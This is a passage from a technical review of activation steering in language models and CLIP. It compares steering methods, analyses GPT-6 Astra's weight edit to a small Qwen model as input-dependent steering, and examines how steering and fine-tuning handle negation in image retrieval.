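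Aparin and Gaintseva then compared addition with rotation, choosing the strength separately for each token so that both methods reached the same γ. Suppose h starts perpendicular to w and the target is γ = 0.7. Addition makes the activation 40% longer and leaves the rest of its content at full size, while rotation keeps the length and shrinks the rest to 71%. At γ = 0.3, addition lengthens the activation by only 5%. They measured the damage using perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next in ordinary text. At high γ, rotation raised perplexity far more than addition did.

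Lengthening the rotated activations repaired some of the damage. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered concepts stayed within about 2.5 percentage points. The largest β tested was 1.2, so a larger value might have done better.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the length of a steered activation matters because a longer one has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. But layers normalise their inputs, so the next layer receives nearly the same input whether the steered activation is long or short. A simpler explanation seems to be that the layer then adds its output to the residual stream, and an output of a given size changes the direction of a short activation more than a long one. If strong steering makes later layers produce bad outputs, those outputs distort a longer activation less.

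Neither explanation fits all the results. With one fixed strength for all tokens, restoring the original length after the addition made little difference. Rotating every token by the same angle raised perplexity much more than a fixed addition with the length restored, even though both methods preserve length. A fixed addition turns long activations less than short ones, so how the push is distributed across tokens probably matters too. All the experiments used mean-difference directions, applied at a single layer three-quarters of the way through each model.

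### Layer, token positions and strength

Researchers usually steer at middle layers, as Panickssery and colleagues did in their tests. At an early layer, the activations may not yet represent a sentence's sentiment, and the many later layers can overwrite the change. Near the output, few layers remain to use the change, so steering mostly raises the scores of individual words such as "great" without affecting what the text goes on to describe.

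One can also steer at many layers, but the pushes add up in the residual stream, so each one has to be smaller. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) consider single-layer edits brittle and spread the steering strength across the network's layers in a bell curve that peaks at one layer.

Which tokens are steered determines whether steering affects how the model processes the prompt, writes the response, or both. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hostile film review. Steering the review's tokens towards positive sentiment changes the information later tokens copy from them, so the summary may report that the critic liked the film. Steering only the response is more likely to produce a cheerful summary that still reports the critic's dislike, though the two effects are hard to separate completely.

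Researchers usually choose the strength by trying several values, generating text with each, and having people or another language model judge the results. Increasing the strength may not simply produce more of the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers towards four different tasks at four different strengths. A strength that works well on the tuning prompts can be wrong for a new prompt. For example, a neutral review may need a strength that would turn an enthusiastic one into gibberish.

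### Strength that depends on the input

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed but compute the strength from the activation itself:

h' = h + (c·h + b)w

Each layer has its own learned "sensing vector" c and constant b. With c = (−0.5, 0) and b = 2.5, a token with a sentiment reading of 3 gets a push of 1, one with a reading of −3 gets a push of 4, and one with a reading of 5 gets none. Three of the earlier interventions are special cases of this formula. If c is zero, the formula adds a constant vector of strength b. If c = −w, it removes the component along w when b = 0 and sets the reading to t when b = t.

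The sensing vector can also respond to things other than the concept being steered. In one demonstration, a Llama model filled in a structured record. The method pushed one field towards positive sentiment and another towards negative, while leaving a copied passage and the format intact. Steering with a fixed strength can't do this because it pushes every token the same way.

To train the method, Hsu and colleagues first found directions with a type of probe called a recursive feature machine, usually from 200 labelled prompts. They then took ten prompts with completions showing the desired behaviour and adjusted c and b to make those completions more probable, keeping the model and the directions fixed. They tested the method on 11 tasks, including positive sentiment, step-by-step mathematics, translation and refusal, with 50 new prompts for each task. The table gives average accuracy in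 percent.

| Model | Probe direction, fixed strength | Probe direction, input-dependent strength | Random direction, fixed strength | Random direction, input-dependent strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 86.5 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 88.0 | 35.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 83.6 | 24.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 22.9 | 46.5 |

The gain was negligible for sentiment (86.0% to 87.5%), so steering at a fixed strength seems to be enough to make a whole text more positive. The gain was much larger for step-by-step mathematics (42% to 76%) and for avoiding repetition (58.5% to 93.8%). The new method was also faster to tune, taking under three minutes for the Qwen model, compared with about an hour to find a fixed strength by trial and error.

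The improvement may not come entirely from adapting to the input. The fixed method used the same strength at every layer, while the new one learned a separate rule for each layer and was trained directly on the desired completions. The researchers also tested DSAS, an earlier method that adapts the push to the input but multiplies it by one overall strength. It did about as well as a fixed push, and they concluded that adapting to the input doesn't help much by itself.

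The results for random directions are a reason to be cautious about inferring what a direction means from how well it steers. With a trained sensing vector, a random direction did better on Qwen than the probe's direction did with a fixed strength. Evidently, choosing when and how hard to push can produce much of the steering effect, even if the direction has no particular connection to the task. The probe's directions did better still with a trained sensing vector. They also detected the concepts with an average accuracy of about 96% across Qwen's layers, compared with about 66% for random directions.

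### A constant addition is a bias term

Adding a fixed vector to activations is the same as changing one of the model's parameters. Let z be the internal activations of an MLP just before its last matrix M. The MLP adds Mz + b to the residual stream, where b is a constant vector called a bias. If a researcher then adds sw at every token, the total is

h + Mz + b + sw = h + Mz + (b + sw)

Adding sw to a layer's activations has exactly the same effect as changing the layer's bias from b to b + sw, as long as sw is added at every token, because a bias applies at every token. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) treats steering vectors as biases and trains one for each layer while leaving the original weights unchanged. In four models tested on two sets of mathematics problems, these vectors matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning and in several cases beat it.

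Many current models have no bias terms, but training can create something close to one. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. On the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, the model scored 15.4% with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and it finished its reasoning on only one or two of them. Syed found the weights for which a small change would most help the model reproduce its own correct, finished answers. Most of these weights multiplied one of four internal numbers that hardly varied from token to token. One of the four averaged −2.69, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

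If the column of weights that multiplies such a number changes by Δ, the residual stream changes by about −2.69Δ at every token, so the edit acts almost exactly like a bias. Training only the four columns, 4,096 weights in all, raised accuracy to about 45%. Syed then calculated the constant vectors that should have the same effect as the edit, one for each of the first three layers, and added them to the original model. On 96 of the problems, the model with the added vectors scored 45.8%, the model with edited weights 42.7% and the original 11.5%. This is good evidence that this fine-tuning worked as a steering vector, though the match wasn't perfect. The model finished 57 answers with the added vectors and 69 with the edited weights.

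### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

An edit to the same model in November 2026 turned out to be input-dependent steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B's mathematics by editing its weights, without gradient training. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. The researchers presented this as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks.

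Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from Astra's published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a productive piece of reasoning and a version that looped without making progress. The mean difference in activations between the looping and productive versions, scaled to length 1, gave a direction u for looping.

Astra then changed the last matrix M of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. The output Mz is a sum of the columns of M, each multiplied by one entry of z. Column mⱼ therefore pushes the model towards looping by an amount proportional to u·mⱼ. Astra replaced some of the columns as follows:

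mⱼ → mⱼ − α(u·mⱼ)u

Setting α = 1 removes the column's component along u. With α = 6, a component of 1 becomes −5, so the column pushes away from looping instead of towards it. On training problems, the original model scored about 9%. Editing every column in the two layers gave 33% with α = 1 and 48% with α = 3, while a random direction gave 12.5%. The final version used α = 6 on only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u in looping text, and scored 55%.

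Every column changes by a multiple of the same vector, so the whole edit is a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ. The vector v has one entry per column: −α(u·mⱼ) for the edited ones and zero for the rest. The new output is

(M + uvᵀ)z = Mz + (v·z)u

The edited model therefore computes the same thing as the original model with u added at every token, with strength v·z. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, conclude that the edit is a special case of context-dependent activation steering. Two of the four researchers had also worked on the contextual steering method, so they had some stake in this conclusion, but the algebra is hard to dispute. The only difference from the earlier formula is that v is applied to the MLP's internal activations instead of the residual stream.

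Syed checked the published weights and found that a single direction accounted for almost all of the change in each layer. The amount the 64 columns originally wrote along u varied by token and was 40–56% larger in looping text than in finished answers. The edit therefore shifts the activations most when the model is looping, which a constant vector could not do.

Finding the direction took Astra about 15 minutes and choosing the strengths about eight hours. Barry replaced the second step with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Its solution is the smallest v, measured by the sum of its absolute entries, that pushes looping tokens away from u by at least a set amount and hardly moves productive ones. With Astra's direction, this took a few minutes of computing. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with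 50.9% for Astra's in the same test.

Wang and colleagues also improved on the edit by training a sensing vector for the same direction. They found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own reasoning. The advantage was smaller in Barry's tests, where a direction from Qwen's text scored 47.8% on MATH-500 and was slightly better than Astra's for following instructions. Since the linear program set new strengths for each direction, it may have compensated for a worse direction.

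*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out that the edit removes an obstacle, looping, and doesn't add mathematical ability. Astra barely improved Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, raising its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier also objected that the original experiment had no comparison with simpler ways of stopping loops. Syed later supplied a comparison by testing gradient-trained edits under the same conditions. Counting only finished answers, Astra's edit scored 52.1% with the full token limit, and a trained edit of 1,398 weights scored 45.7%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the trained edit scored 39.5%. Combining Astra's edit with a larger trained edit at half strength gave 62.2% with the full limit. The trained edits and Astra's acted in different layers and along nearly perpendicular directions, so there was more than one way to stop the loops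 in the model they tested.

The equivalence is only partial. A weight change of rank r adds up to r directions to a matrix's output, each with its own strength, so ordinary fine-tuning usually does much more than push activations along a single direction. Changes to the query and key weights, which determine how much each token attends to the others, affect the residual stream only indirectly. Rotation and mixing depend on the activation's length in a way that no fixed matrix can reproduce. A fixed matrix also can't push activations in the response while leaving identical ones in the prompt unchanged.

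## A negation direction in CLIP

Given the query "a dog not on a beach", CLIP tends to return photos of dogs on beaches. CLIP ranks photos only by the angle between their embeddings and the query's, and this query's embedding is close to that of "a dog on a beach". Negation is a good test case for steering because CLIP clearly gets it wrong and anyone can check a fix by looking at the photos.

### How CLIP treats "no"

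*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how CLIP ranks photos for the queries "a X" and "no X". X was one of the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photos. For "a X", a photo with the object outscored a photo without it 88% of the time. The negated query should reverse the order, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. For "no X", a photo without the object outscored a photo with it only 11.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

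Adding "not" to a query does change its text embedding. When Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X", the difference had a length of 0.31, on a scale where each embedding has length 1, so the two embeddings are about 18 degrees apart. But this change barely lowers the scores of photos containing the object.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues built NegBench, the most widely used benchmark for this problem, in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025). It has 79,000 examples across photos, videos and medical images. For each photo, they listed objects that were present and absent objects that often appear with them. They put these into templates and had a language model paraphrase the results. In the retrieval task, the model has to find a photo given its ordinary caption and an added statement such as "There is no x in the image". In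 the multiple-choice task, the model has to pick the one correct description out of four.

On the multiple-choice questions for the VOC2007 photo collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer was affirmative and 3% of the time when it was negated. Guessing would give 25%. A model can fall that far below chance by matching content words and ignoring "not". If a photo shows a dog and no cat, "This image does not include a cat" is true, but such a model scores "This image does not include a dog" higher because it contains the word "dog". Alhamoud and colleagues call this affirmation bias. Versions of CLIP with 86 million to 632 million parameters all had it, so a larger model doesn't seem to help.

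Scores on this benchmark are hard to compare between papers. For the small version of CLIP on the COCO questions, Alhamoud and colleagues report about 39%, *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 24.4%, and *TNG-CLIP* (Cai, Thomason and Rostami, 2025) reports 16.3%. The papers may have used different versions of the questions or scored them differently, so comparisons within one paper are safer.

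### Why training teaches CLIP so little about negation

People who caption photos describe what is in them. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs used to train several open versions of CLIP, and found a negation term in only 0.70% of its 414 million captions. In many of those captions, the negation was not about what the image shows. One, from a recipe for ribs, included "You will NOT fail with this technique". OpenAI trained the original CLIP on a different collection, but its captions, also from the web, are probably similar.

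The training task also does little to make CLIP learn from the useful captions. At LAION's rate, about 230 of the 32,768 captions in a training batch would contain a negation, but the batch would almost never contain both "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". Without the second caption, a model can match the image to the right caption from "dog" and "grass" alone. Researchers often say that CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words, meaning that it relies on which words appear and mostly ignores how they combine.

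If missing data were the only cause, adding negated captions should fix the model. Several groups have tried this, and three of their models serve as comparisons for steering. NegCLIP was trained on captions paired with deliberately altered versions, such as "a child kissing an old person" and "an old person kissing a child." *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) introduced ConCLIP, fine-tuning CLIP's text encoder on negated captions made from templates and adding distractor images to the training task. Alhamoud and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negation, and later work calls this model CLIP-CC12M.

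ConCLIP seems to have learned to score captions higher when they contain a negation, almost regardless of what they negate. Alhamoud and colleagues found that it gave templated captions of the form "A but not B" nearly the same embedding whatever A and B were. Cai and colleagues scored it separately on affirmative and negated answers in NegBench's COCO questions. It got 36.7% of the negated ones right, compared with 16.9% for plain CLIP, but only 0.05% of the affirmative ones, compared with 21.9%. CLIP-CC12M improved on plain CLIP for both kinds, to 41.7% and 56.5%.

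Park, Lee and colleagues chose more carefully which objects their captions negated. One language model listed objects that might plausibly appear in a photo, a second model checked the photo to confirm that they were absent, and the first then rewrote the caption to mention the absence. They added captions based on questions about photos whose answer was "no". Fine-tuning the text encoder on 229,000 of these photo-caption pairs gave NegationCLIP, which raised accuracy on a test of distinguishing "there are" from "there are no" from 71.0% to 80.2%. When they made the first kind of caption with random absent objects instead of plausible ones, accuracy reached only 73.8%. So the choice of negated objects matters, as well as how often "no" appears in the data.

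Even so, none of these models passes the simple test with "no X". Alshehri and colleagues tested six fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and all of them usually ranked photos containing the object higher. NegationCLIP did best, ranking the photo without the object higher 19.0% of the time. CLIP-CC12M, which they call CLIP-NegFull, scored 12.7%, barely more than plain CLIP, and NegCLIP only 9.3%. A bare "no X" is an odd thing to search for, so the test may be harder than ordinary use, but a model that handles negation correctly should score above 50%.

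Fine-tuning can also disrupt abilities the model already had. In the same study, recall on ordinary COCO captions, meaning the share of queries that returned the right photo in the top five, fell from 55.3% to 52.3% with ConCLIP. It rose to 69.3% with NegCLIP, though NegCLIP's rankings differed noticeably from CLIP's. The evidence on object recognition conflicts. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports a notable loss of ImageNet accuracy for ConCLIP, while Park, Lee and colleagues measured a small gain, from 62.0% to 63.1%.

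### Following the negation signal through the text encoder

In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) traced how CLIP's text encoder handles negating words such as "no", before anyone had tried to steer the model towards negation. They used 505 examples from the VALSE benchmark, each with a photo and two captions, one true and one false, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP scored the true caption higher in 68.6% of the examples.

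Their method, causal tracing, copies activations from one run of the model into another. They first ran the negated caption and saved every activation. They then ran the affirmative caption, with "some" inserted so that the two had equal length, and replaced the activation of one token at one layer with the saved one. If S is the similarity between the photo and a caption, the effect of the replacement is

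effect = (S_affirmative − S_replaced) / (S_affirmative − S_negated)

An effect of 1 means replacing this single activation is enough to make the model score the affirmative caption as if it were the negated one, and an effect of 0 means the replacement changes nothing.

CLIP often gets these examples wrong or scores both captions nearly the same, which leaves little effect to trace. The main results therefore cover only the 153 examples that CLIP got clearly right. The table gives the average effects for the 81 of those in which the negated caption was false. The encoder has twelve layers. It adds an end marker after the last word, and the marker's final activation becomes the embedding.

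| Position of the replaced activation | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation cue | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| First token of the object's name | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Full stop | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| End marker | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

Up to layer 3, most of the signal is at the cue. At layer 4 it moves towards the end of the sentence, and from layer 8 it gathers at the end marker. Attention patterns fit this account. Only about 8% of the encoder's attention heads, the units that copy information between tokens, attended noticeably more to "no" than to the word that replaced it. The most selective head, in layer 4, linked the cue to the full stop. When the negated caption was the true one, the object's name had a larger effect, reaching 0.60 at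 layer 4.

The heads attended to the cue in much the same way whether CLIP got the example right or wrong, so the errors don't seem to come from those heads missing the word "no". Later processing of the signal must matter, but Quantmeyer and colleagues say their method can't explain it. They also found that accuracy rose to 85% when they kept only photos in which the object filled at least a tenth of the picture, so some errors may come more from difficulty detecting the object than from misunderstanding the sentence.

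### Building the direction

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether the signal could be turned into a steering direction. They took 4,000 captions from COCO and had a language model negate each one, varying the negation cue so that the direction wouldn't depend on a single word. They ran all the captions through CLIP's text encoder and recorded the activation of the end marker at every layer. They trained a linear probe at each layer to tell original captions from negated ones, and set some captions aside for testing.

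In all three sizes of CLIP tested, the probe was at least 99% accurate on the test captions at layer 4, the same layer where Quantmeyer and colleagues saw the signal arrive near the end of the sentence. Accuracy was higher in the middle layers than in the early or late ones.

The probe could be relying on a shallow cue, such as the presence of a word like "no" or the length of the caption. Negating a sentence usually adds words, which moves the end marker to a later position, and Sammani and colleagues don't report a control for length. The probe also didn't need to identify which object a caption negated, because every negated caption had the same label.

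To steer, they applied the mixing rule described earlier to the end marker's activation at each layer, with a = 0.13 and that layer's probe direction as w. Steering only the layers where the probe was most accurate made no notable difference. The whole procedure needs 4,000 captions and no images, while CLIP-CC12M needed about 12 million image-text pairs.

In CLIP's text encoder, each token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens, and the end marker comes after all the words. Steering the end marker therefore does not change the representations of "dog", "not" and "beach". It can change only what information the end marker takes from those tokens at later layers and how the MLPs then process it.

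### Judging search results with two questions

NegBench's retrieval task counts only one photo as correct for each query, the one the caption was written for. For the query "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight," COCO contains many photos of empty kitchens, but a model that returns any of the others gets no credit. Sammani and colleagues call these correct results false negatives because the benchmark counts them as errors. A model can also improve its score by getting better at matching kitchens, without getting better at negation.

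They replaced the answer key with a multimodal language model that judges each returned photo. For every query, another language model writes two questions. The first is whether the photo fits the rest of the query. If the judge answers yes, it then answers the second, which is whether the negated thing is present, and the photo counts as correct only if that answer is no. The first question stops a model like ConCLIP from getting credit for an irrelevant photo that happens not to contain the negated object. The judges were three sizes of Qwen3-VL, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

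Sammani and colleagues first used this method to score the existing models on NegBench. The table gives percentages for the top-ranked photo, using the largest judge. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of relevant photos that also matched the negation.

| Model | Fits the rest of the query | Passes both questions | Share of relevant photos that respect the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
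| CLIP | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| ConCLIP | 47.2 | 41.6 | 88 |
| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 49.9 | 43.8 | 88 |

NegCLIP has by far the best total, but nearly all of its advantage comes from finding relevant photos. Among the relevant photos each of the four models retrieves, about the same share satisfy the negation. The share is 85% even for plain CLIP, which ranks photos almost identically for "a X" and "no X". Kim, Choi and colleagues explain that the negated object seldom appears together with the wanted one in NegBench's photo collections, so a model can do well by ignoring the negated part of the query. A score on NegBench's retrieval task, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles negation. Sammani and colleagues did not report NegBench results for steering.

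### Results on short queries

They tested steering on SimpleNeg, a set of 900 queries that they wrote with a language model and checked by hand. Each query names at most two objects, attributes or actions and negates one thing, as in a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. The models used the smallest of the three CLIP versions and searched 25,000 COCO photos, five times as many as in NegBench. The table gives the percentage of photos or queries that passed both questions.

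| Model | Top photo, 32B judge | Top photo, 8B judge | Top photo, 4B judge | Average over top five, 32B judge | At least one of top five, 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 44.9 | 84.7 |
| ConCLIP | 30.7 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 30.2 | 63.8 |
| NegCLIP | 46.0 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 45.7 | 83.1 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 53.1 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 49.8 | 88.0 |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 98.0 |

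With the largest judge, steering raised the share of correct top photos from 44.9% to 54.3%, or about 85 more queries out of 900. Chance is very unlikely to produce a difference that large. With the other two judges, the gain was 7 to 8 points instead of 9.

The comparison with CLIP-CC12M is much closer. For the top photo, steering was 1.2 points ahead with the largest judge, but CLIP-CC12M was ahead by 2.2 and 1.0 points with the smaller ones. With 900 queries, each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the two methods are roughly tied on this measure. Steering led on the other two measures with every judge. Its lead on the average over the top five was 3.5 points with the largest judge and 0.9 and 1.5 points with the others. This is still a good result for steering, because it needs only a few thousand captions, while CLIP-CC12M needed 12 million training pairs.

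The 98.0% in the last column is strangely high. With plain CLIP, most of the top five photos are right for easy queries and none are right for hard ones. If every photo for every query independently had a 53.3% chance of being right, about 97.8% of queries would have at least one correct photo. Steering does about as well as that, so either it makes all queries almost equally hard or something else about the results is unusual. With the smaller judges, the figure is 94%, which is less extreme but still well above the other models.

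Sammani and colleagues chose a = 0.13 by trying several strengths and comparing the share of correct top photos. Larger values made the results worse. They don't mention separate tuning queries, and they describe the choice as consistent across all the judges, so they may have tuned the strength on SimpleNeg itself. Tuning one number this way can't explain a gain of 9 points, but it could easily account for the one-point lead over CLIP-CC12M, which had no setting tuned on these queries.

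The SimpleNeg results also don't show which of the two questions steering improved, because they give only a combined score. The NegBench results report the two separately. If steered CLIP mostly returned more relevant photos, the direction would be doing something other than negating. The example searches suggest that at least some of the gain comes from handling negation better. For "a kitchen with no fridge", plain CLIP's first two photos were right and the next three were wrong. NegCLIP returned kitchens with fridges, ConCLIP returned toilets, and all five of the steered model's photos were correct. But a few chosen examples can't establish how often this happens.

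The comparison leaves out NegationCLIP, the best-performing fine-tuned model in Alshehri and colleagues' test. So the results don't establish that steering is better than fine-tuning in general.

### Ten queries about unusual images

Sammani and colleagues also made a small benchmark, N-COCO, to test whether the direction works on scenes absent from COCO and most of the web. It has ten queries, such as "a book not made of paper" and "a giraffe but not outdoors". For each query, an image generator produced ten pictures that satisfied it, such as a book made of glass, and ten that violated it. A person checked all 200 pictures.

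These images are out of distribution for CLIP's training data. The queries differ in content from the COCO captions used to build the direction, but they are less unusual than the images because they are still short English phrases with an ordinary negation cue such as "not".

Recall at 1, the share of queries whose top image was correct, was 0.80 with steering, 0.60 for plain CLIP, 0.50 for both NegCLIP and CLIP-CC12M, and zero for ConCLIP. At the most lenient cutoff, steering, plain CLIP and CLIP-CC12M all reached 0.90.

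With ten queries, these figures mean that steering got eight right, plain CLIP six, and the two fine-tuned models five each. If steering corrected two of CLIP's errors and introduced none, both differences would favor steering by chance a quarter of the time. The right baseline for the scores is a model that finds the giraffes but picks at random between indoor and outdoor ones. It would choose a correct image half the time, and would get eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time.

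Sammani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on synthetic captions may overfit and reduce robustness, while steering generalises. They may be right, but their evidence against fine-tuning is that each fine-tuned model got one fewer query right than plain CLIP. The test does give some reason to think that steering doesn't fail on unusual images, even though the direction was built from captions alone. Measuring an advantage for steering would take a few hundred queries.

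### Which object does the direction negate?

Every negated query gets the same direction, whether it excludes beaches, fridges or cashiers. At the last layer, this severely limits what steering can do. Let t be the query's final activation, i the embedding of an image and w the direction. Leaving aside CLIP's final normalisation and projection, which don't affect the argument, mixing gives each image a score proportional to

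(1 − a)(t·i) + a‖t‖(w·i)

The first term is the original score, slightly reduced. The second is a bonus that depends on the image through w·i, which doesn't involve the query. The query's length can change the size of the bonus, but the same images always get the largest bonus.

For example, CLIP might compare a photo of a dog on a lawn with one of a dog on a beach. For "a dog not on a beach", plain CLIP might score the lawn photo 0.27 and the beach photo 0.30. If steering adds 0.04 to the lawn photo's score, that photo correctly ranks first. For "a dog not on a lawn", plain CLIP might score the lawn photo 0.30 and the beach photo 0.27. Steering adds the same 0.04 to the lawn photo's score, which worsens the error by increasing its lead from 0.03 to 0.07.

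A fixed bonus could still raise the average score on a benchmark. Suppose that w·i is high for uncluttered photos. These contain few objects, so they're more likely to satisfy "no fridge", "no pedestrians" and most other exclusions. Favouring them would improve the results for many negated queries, regardless of which object each query excludes. Kim, Choi and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on negated captions tends to produce a general offset like this. The word "without" appears in a large share of the training examples, while any particular object is negated in very few, so the model mostly learns what the examples have in common. A general offset lowers the scores of objects that the query never mentioned as well as the score of the excluded object.

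Alshehri and colleagues report relevant evidence, although they didn't study steering. For 77 objects, they took the embedding of "not a X" and removed the part that lay along the embedding of "a X". The remainders for different objects had an average cosine of 0.65, which suggests that CLIP's output has a shared negation direction. Ranking photos by an object's own remainder put a photo without the object ahead of one with it about 65% of the time. When they swapped the remainders, so that the one for "not a dog" ranked photos for cats, this fell to 51%, about the same as guessing. Swapping preserves what the remainders share but loses what is specific to each object. The shared direction at the output is therefore almost useless for excluding a given object, and whatever useful information there is lies in the part that differs between objects.

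They also compared each remainder with 1,000 random directions, and on average it did better than about 80% of them. This is a modest result for a direction that is supposed to represent "not", and it shows that random directions can do fairly well on a single object by chance.

If steering helps with the particular object a query excludes, that help must come from the later layers. The fixed push at an intermediate layer changes the end marker's activation, and therefore how much the marker attends to "not", "dog" and "beach" and how the MLPs combine what it copies. These steps aren't linear, so the same push can have different effects on different queries. For example, it might strengthen a weak signal that already ties the negation to "beach", or it might make the end marker copy less of "beach". Sammani and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation, but also with a general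 preference for uncluttered photos.

### Missing controls

Steering with random directions of the same length could distinguish these explanations. The mixing rule discards 13% of the end marker's activation at each layer whatever the direction, and weakening the query's content might improve some results by itself, since CLIP's main error is to match the negated word too strongly. Sammani and colleagues report no test with random directions or with directions from shuffled labels. Such a test would be useful because Hsu and colleagues had earlier found that random directions with a trained strength steered language models surprisingly well. Steering with −w would also help, because it should make the results worse if w represents negation.

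They also don't report what steering does to affirmative queries. Their method applies the push only when a query contains negation, so it needs a way to detect negation. A list of cues would handle most cases but would wrongly flag "no smoking sign" and "no fewer than 3 dogs", two examples from the instructions Alshehri and colleagues gave their own query parser. Anyone building a search engine would need to know how much a mistaken push harms the results. If the judges also preferred the photos returned for affirmative queries after steering, that would suggest the direction improves retrieval in general and has no special connection with negation.

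Another useful test would pair each query with its reverse, such as "a dog without a cat" and "a cat without a dog", and include many photos that contain both animals. If steering only adds a bonus that favours the same photos for every query, it can help push down the photos with both animals, but it can't raise photos of dogs alone above photos of cats alone for one query and do the opposite for the other. To isolate the negated object, a researcher could compare "a park with a dog but no cat" and "a park with a cat but no dog" on photos of parks with just one of the animals, and check whether steering increases the right photo's margin over the other for both queries. If it does, the later layers must be using the fixed direction differently depending on the query.

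## Whether a single vector can express "not"

A general negation direction carries no information about which object a query excludes. An older approach subtracts the excluded object itself. *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval* (Widdows, 2003) applied this approach to document search. For a query such as "web NOT internet", most search engines found documents about webs and then deleted those that contained the word "internet". Widdows instead subtracted "internet" from the query vector, so that someone interested in spiders would also avoid documents about computing that never use the word "internet".

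### Subtracting the unwanted meaning

If b has length 1, Widdows's operator is

a NOT b = a − (a·b)b

This is the component removal described earlier, with the direction taken from the unwanted term. Suppose the query a and the unwanted term b both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8. The result, a − 0.8b, has a dot product of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 with b. Its length is 0.6 and its dot product with a is 0.36, so its cosine with a is 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. The result has no similarity to b, but it is also less similar to a, because the operator removes what a and b have in common.

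That loss does little harm when b is one sense of an ambiguous word. *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, gives the example of "suit", whose vector is roughly the sum of a lawsuit part and a clothing part. Making that vector perpendicular to "lawsuit" leaves mostly the clothing part. But for "dog NOT cat", the operator also removes whatever represents animals and pets, which the searcher presumably wanted to keep.

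Widdows's method cut the occurrence of synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted term by as much as 76% compared with deleting documents by keyword. The survey also describes a later experiment in which making the average of five relevant documents perpendicular to one irrelevant document improved a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 10.8%.

Widdows took the operator from quantum logic, where "NOT b" is the set of all vectors perpendicular to b. In a 512-dimensional space, this set has 511 dimensions. The expression "a NOT b" selects the vector in the set that is nearest to a. So "a dog but not a cat" specifies a single query vector, while "not a cat" alone leaves it largely open.

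### SpaceVLM's direction

*SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) brought object-specific subtraction to CLIP. A language model splits a query like "A but not N" into two affirmative captions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and CLIP embeds each one. Each embedding is surrounded by a cap, the set of unit vectors whose cosine with the embedding is at least some threshold. Matching images should lie in A's cap but outside N's, and the method scores each image by its cosine with the centre of that region.

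To find the centre, measure angles from N towards A. Let θ be the angle between the two embeddings and α = arccos(t) the radius of each cap. A's cap runs from θ − α to θ + α, and N's cap extends to α. If the caps overlap, the part of A's cap outside N's runs from α to θ + α, so its midpoint is at α + θ/2. This is on the far side of A from N, by an angle of α − θ/2. A unit vector at angle φ from N equals (sin φ · A + sin(θ − φ) · N) / sin θ, and setting φ = α + θ/2 gives

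d = [sin(α + θ/2) A − sin(α − θ/2) N] / sin θ

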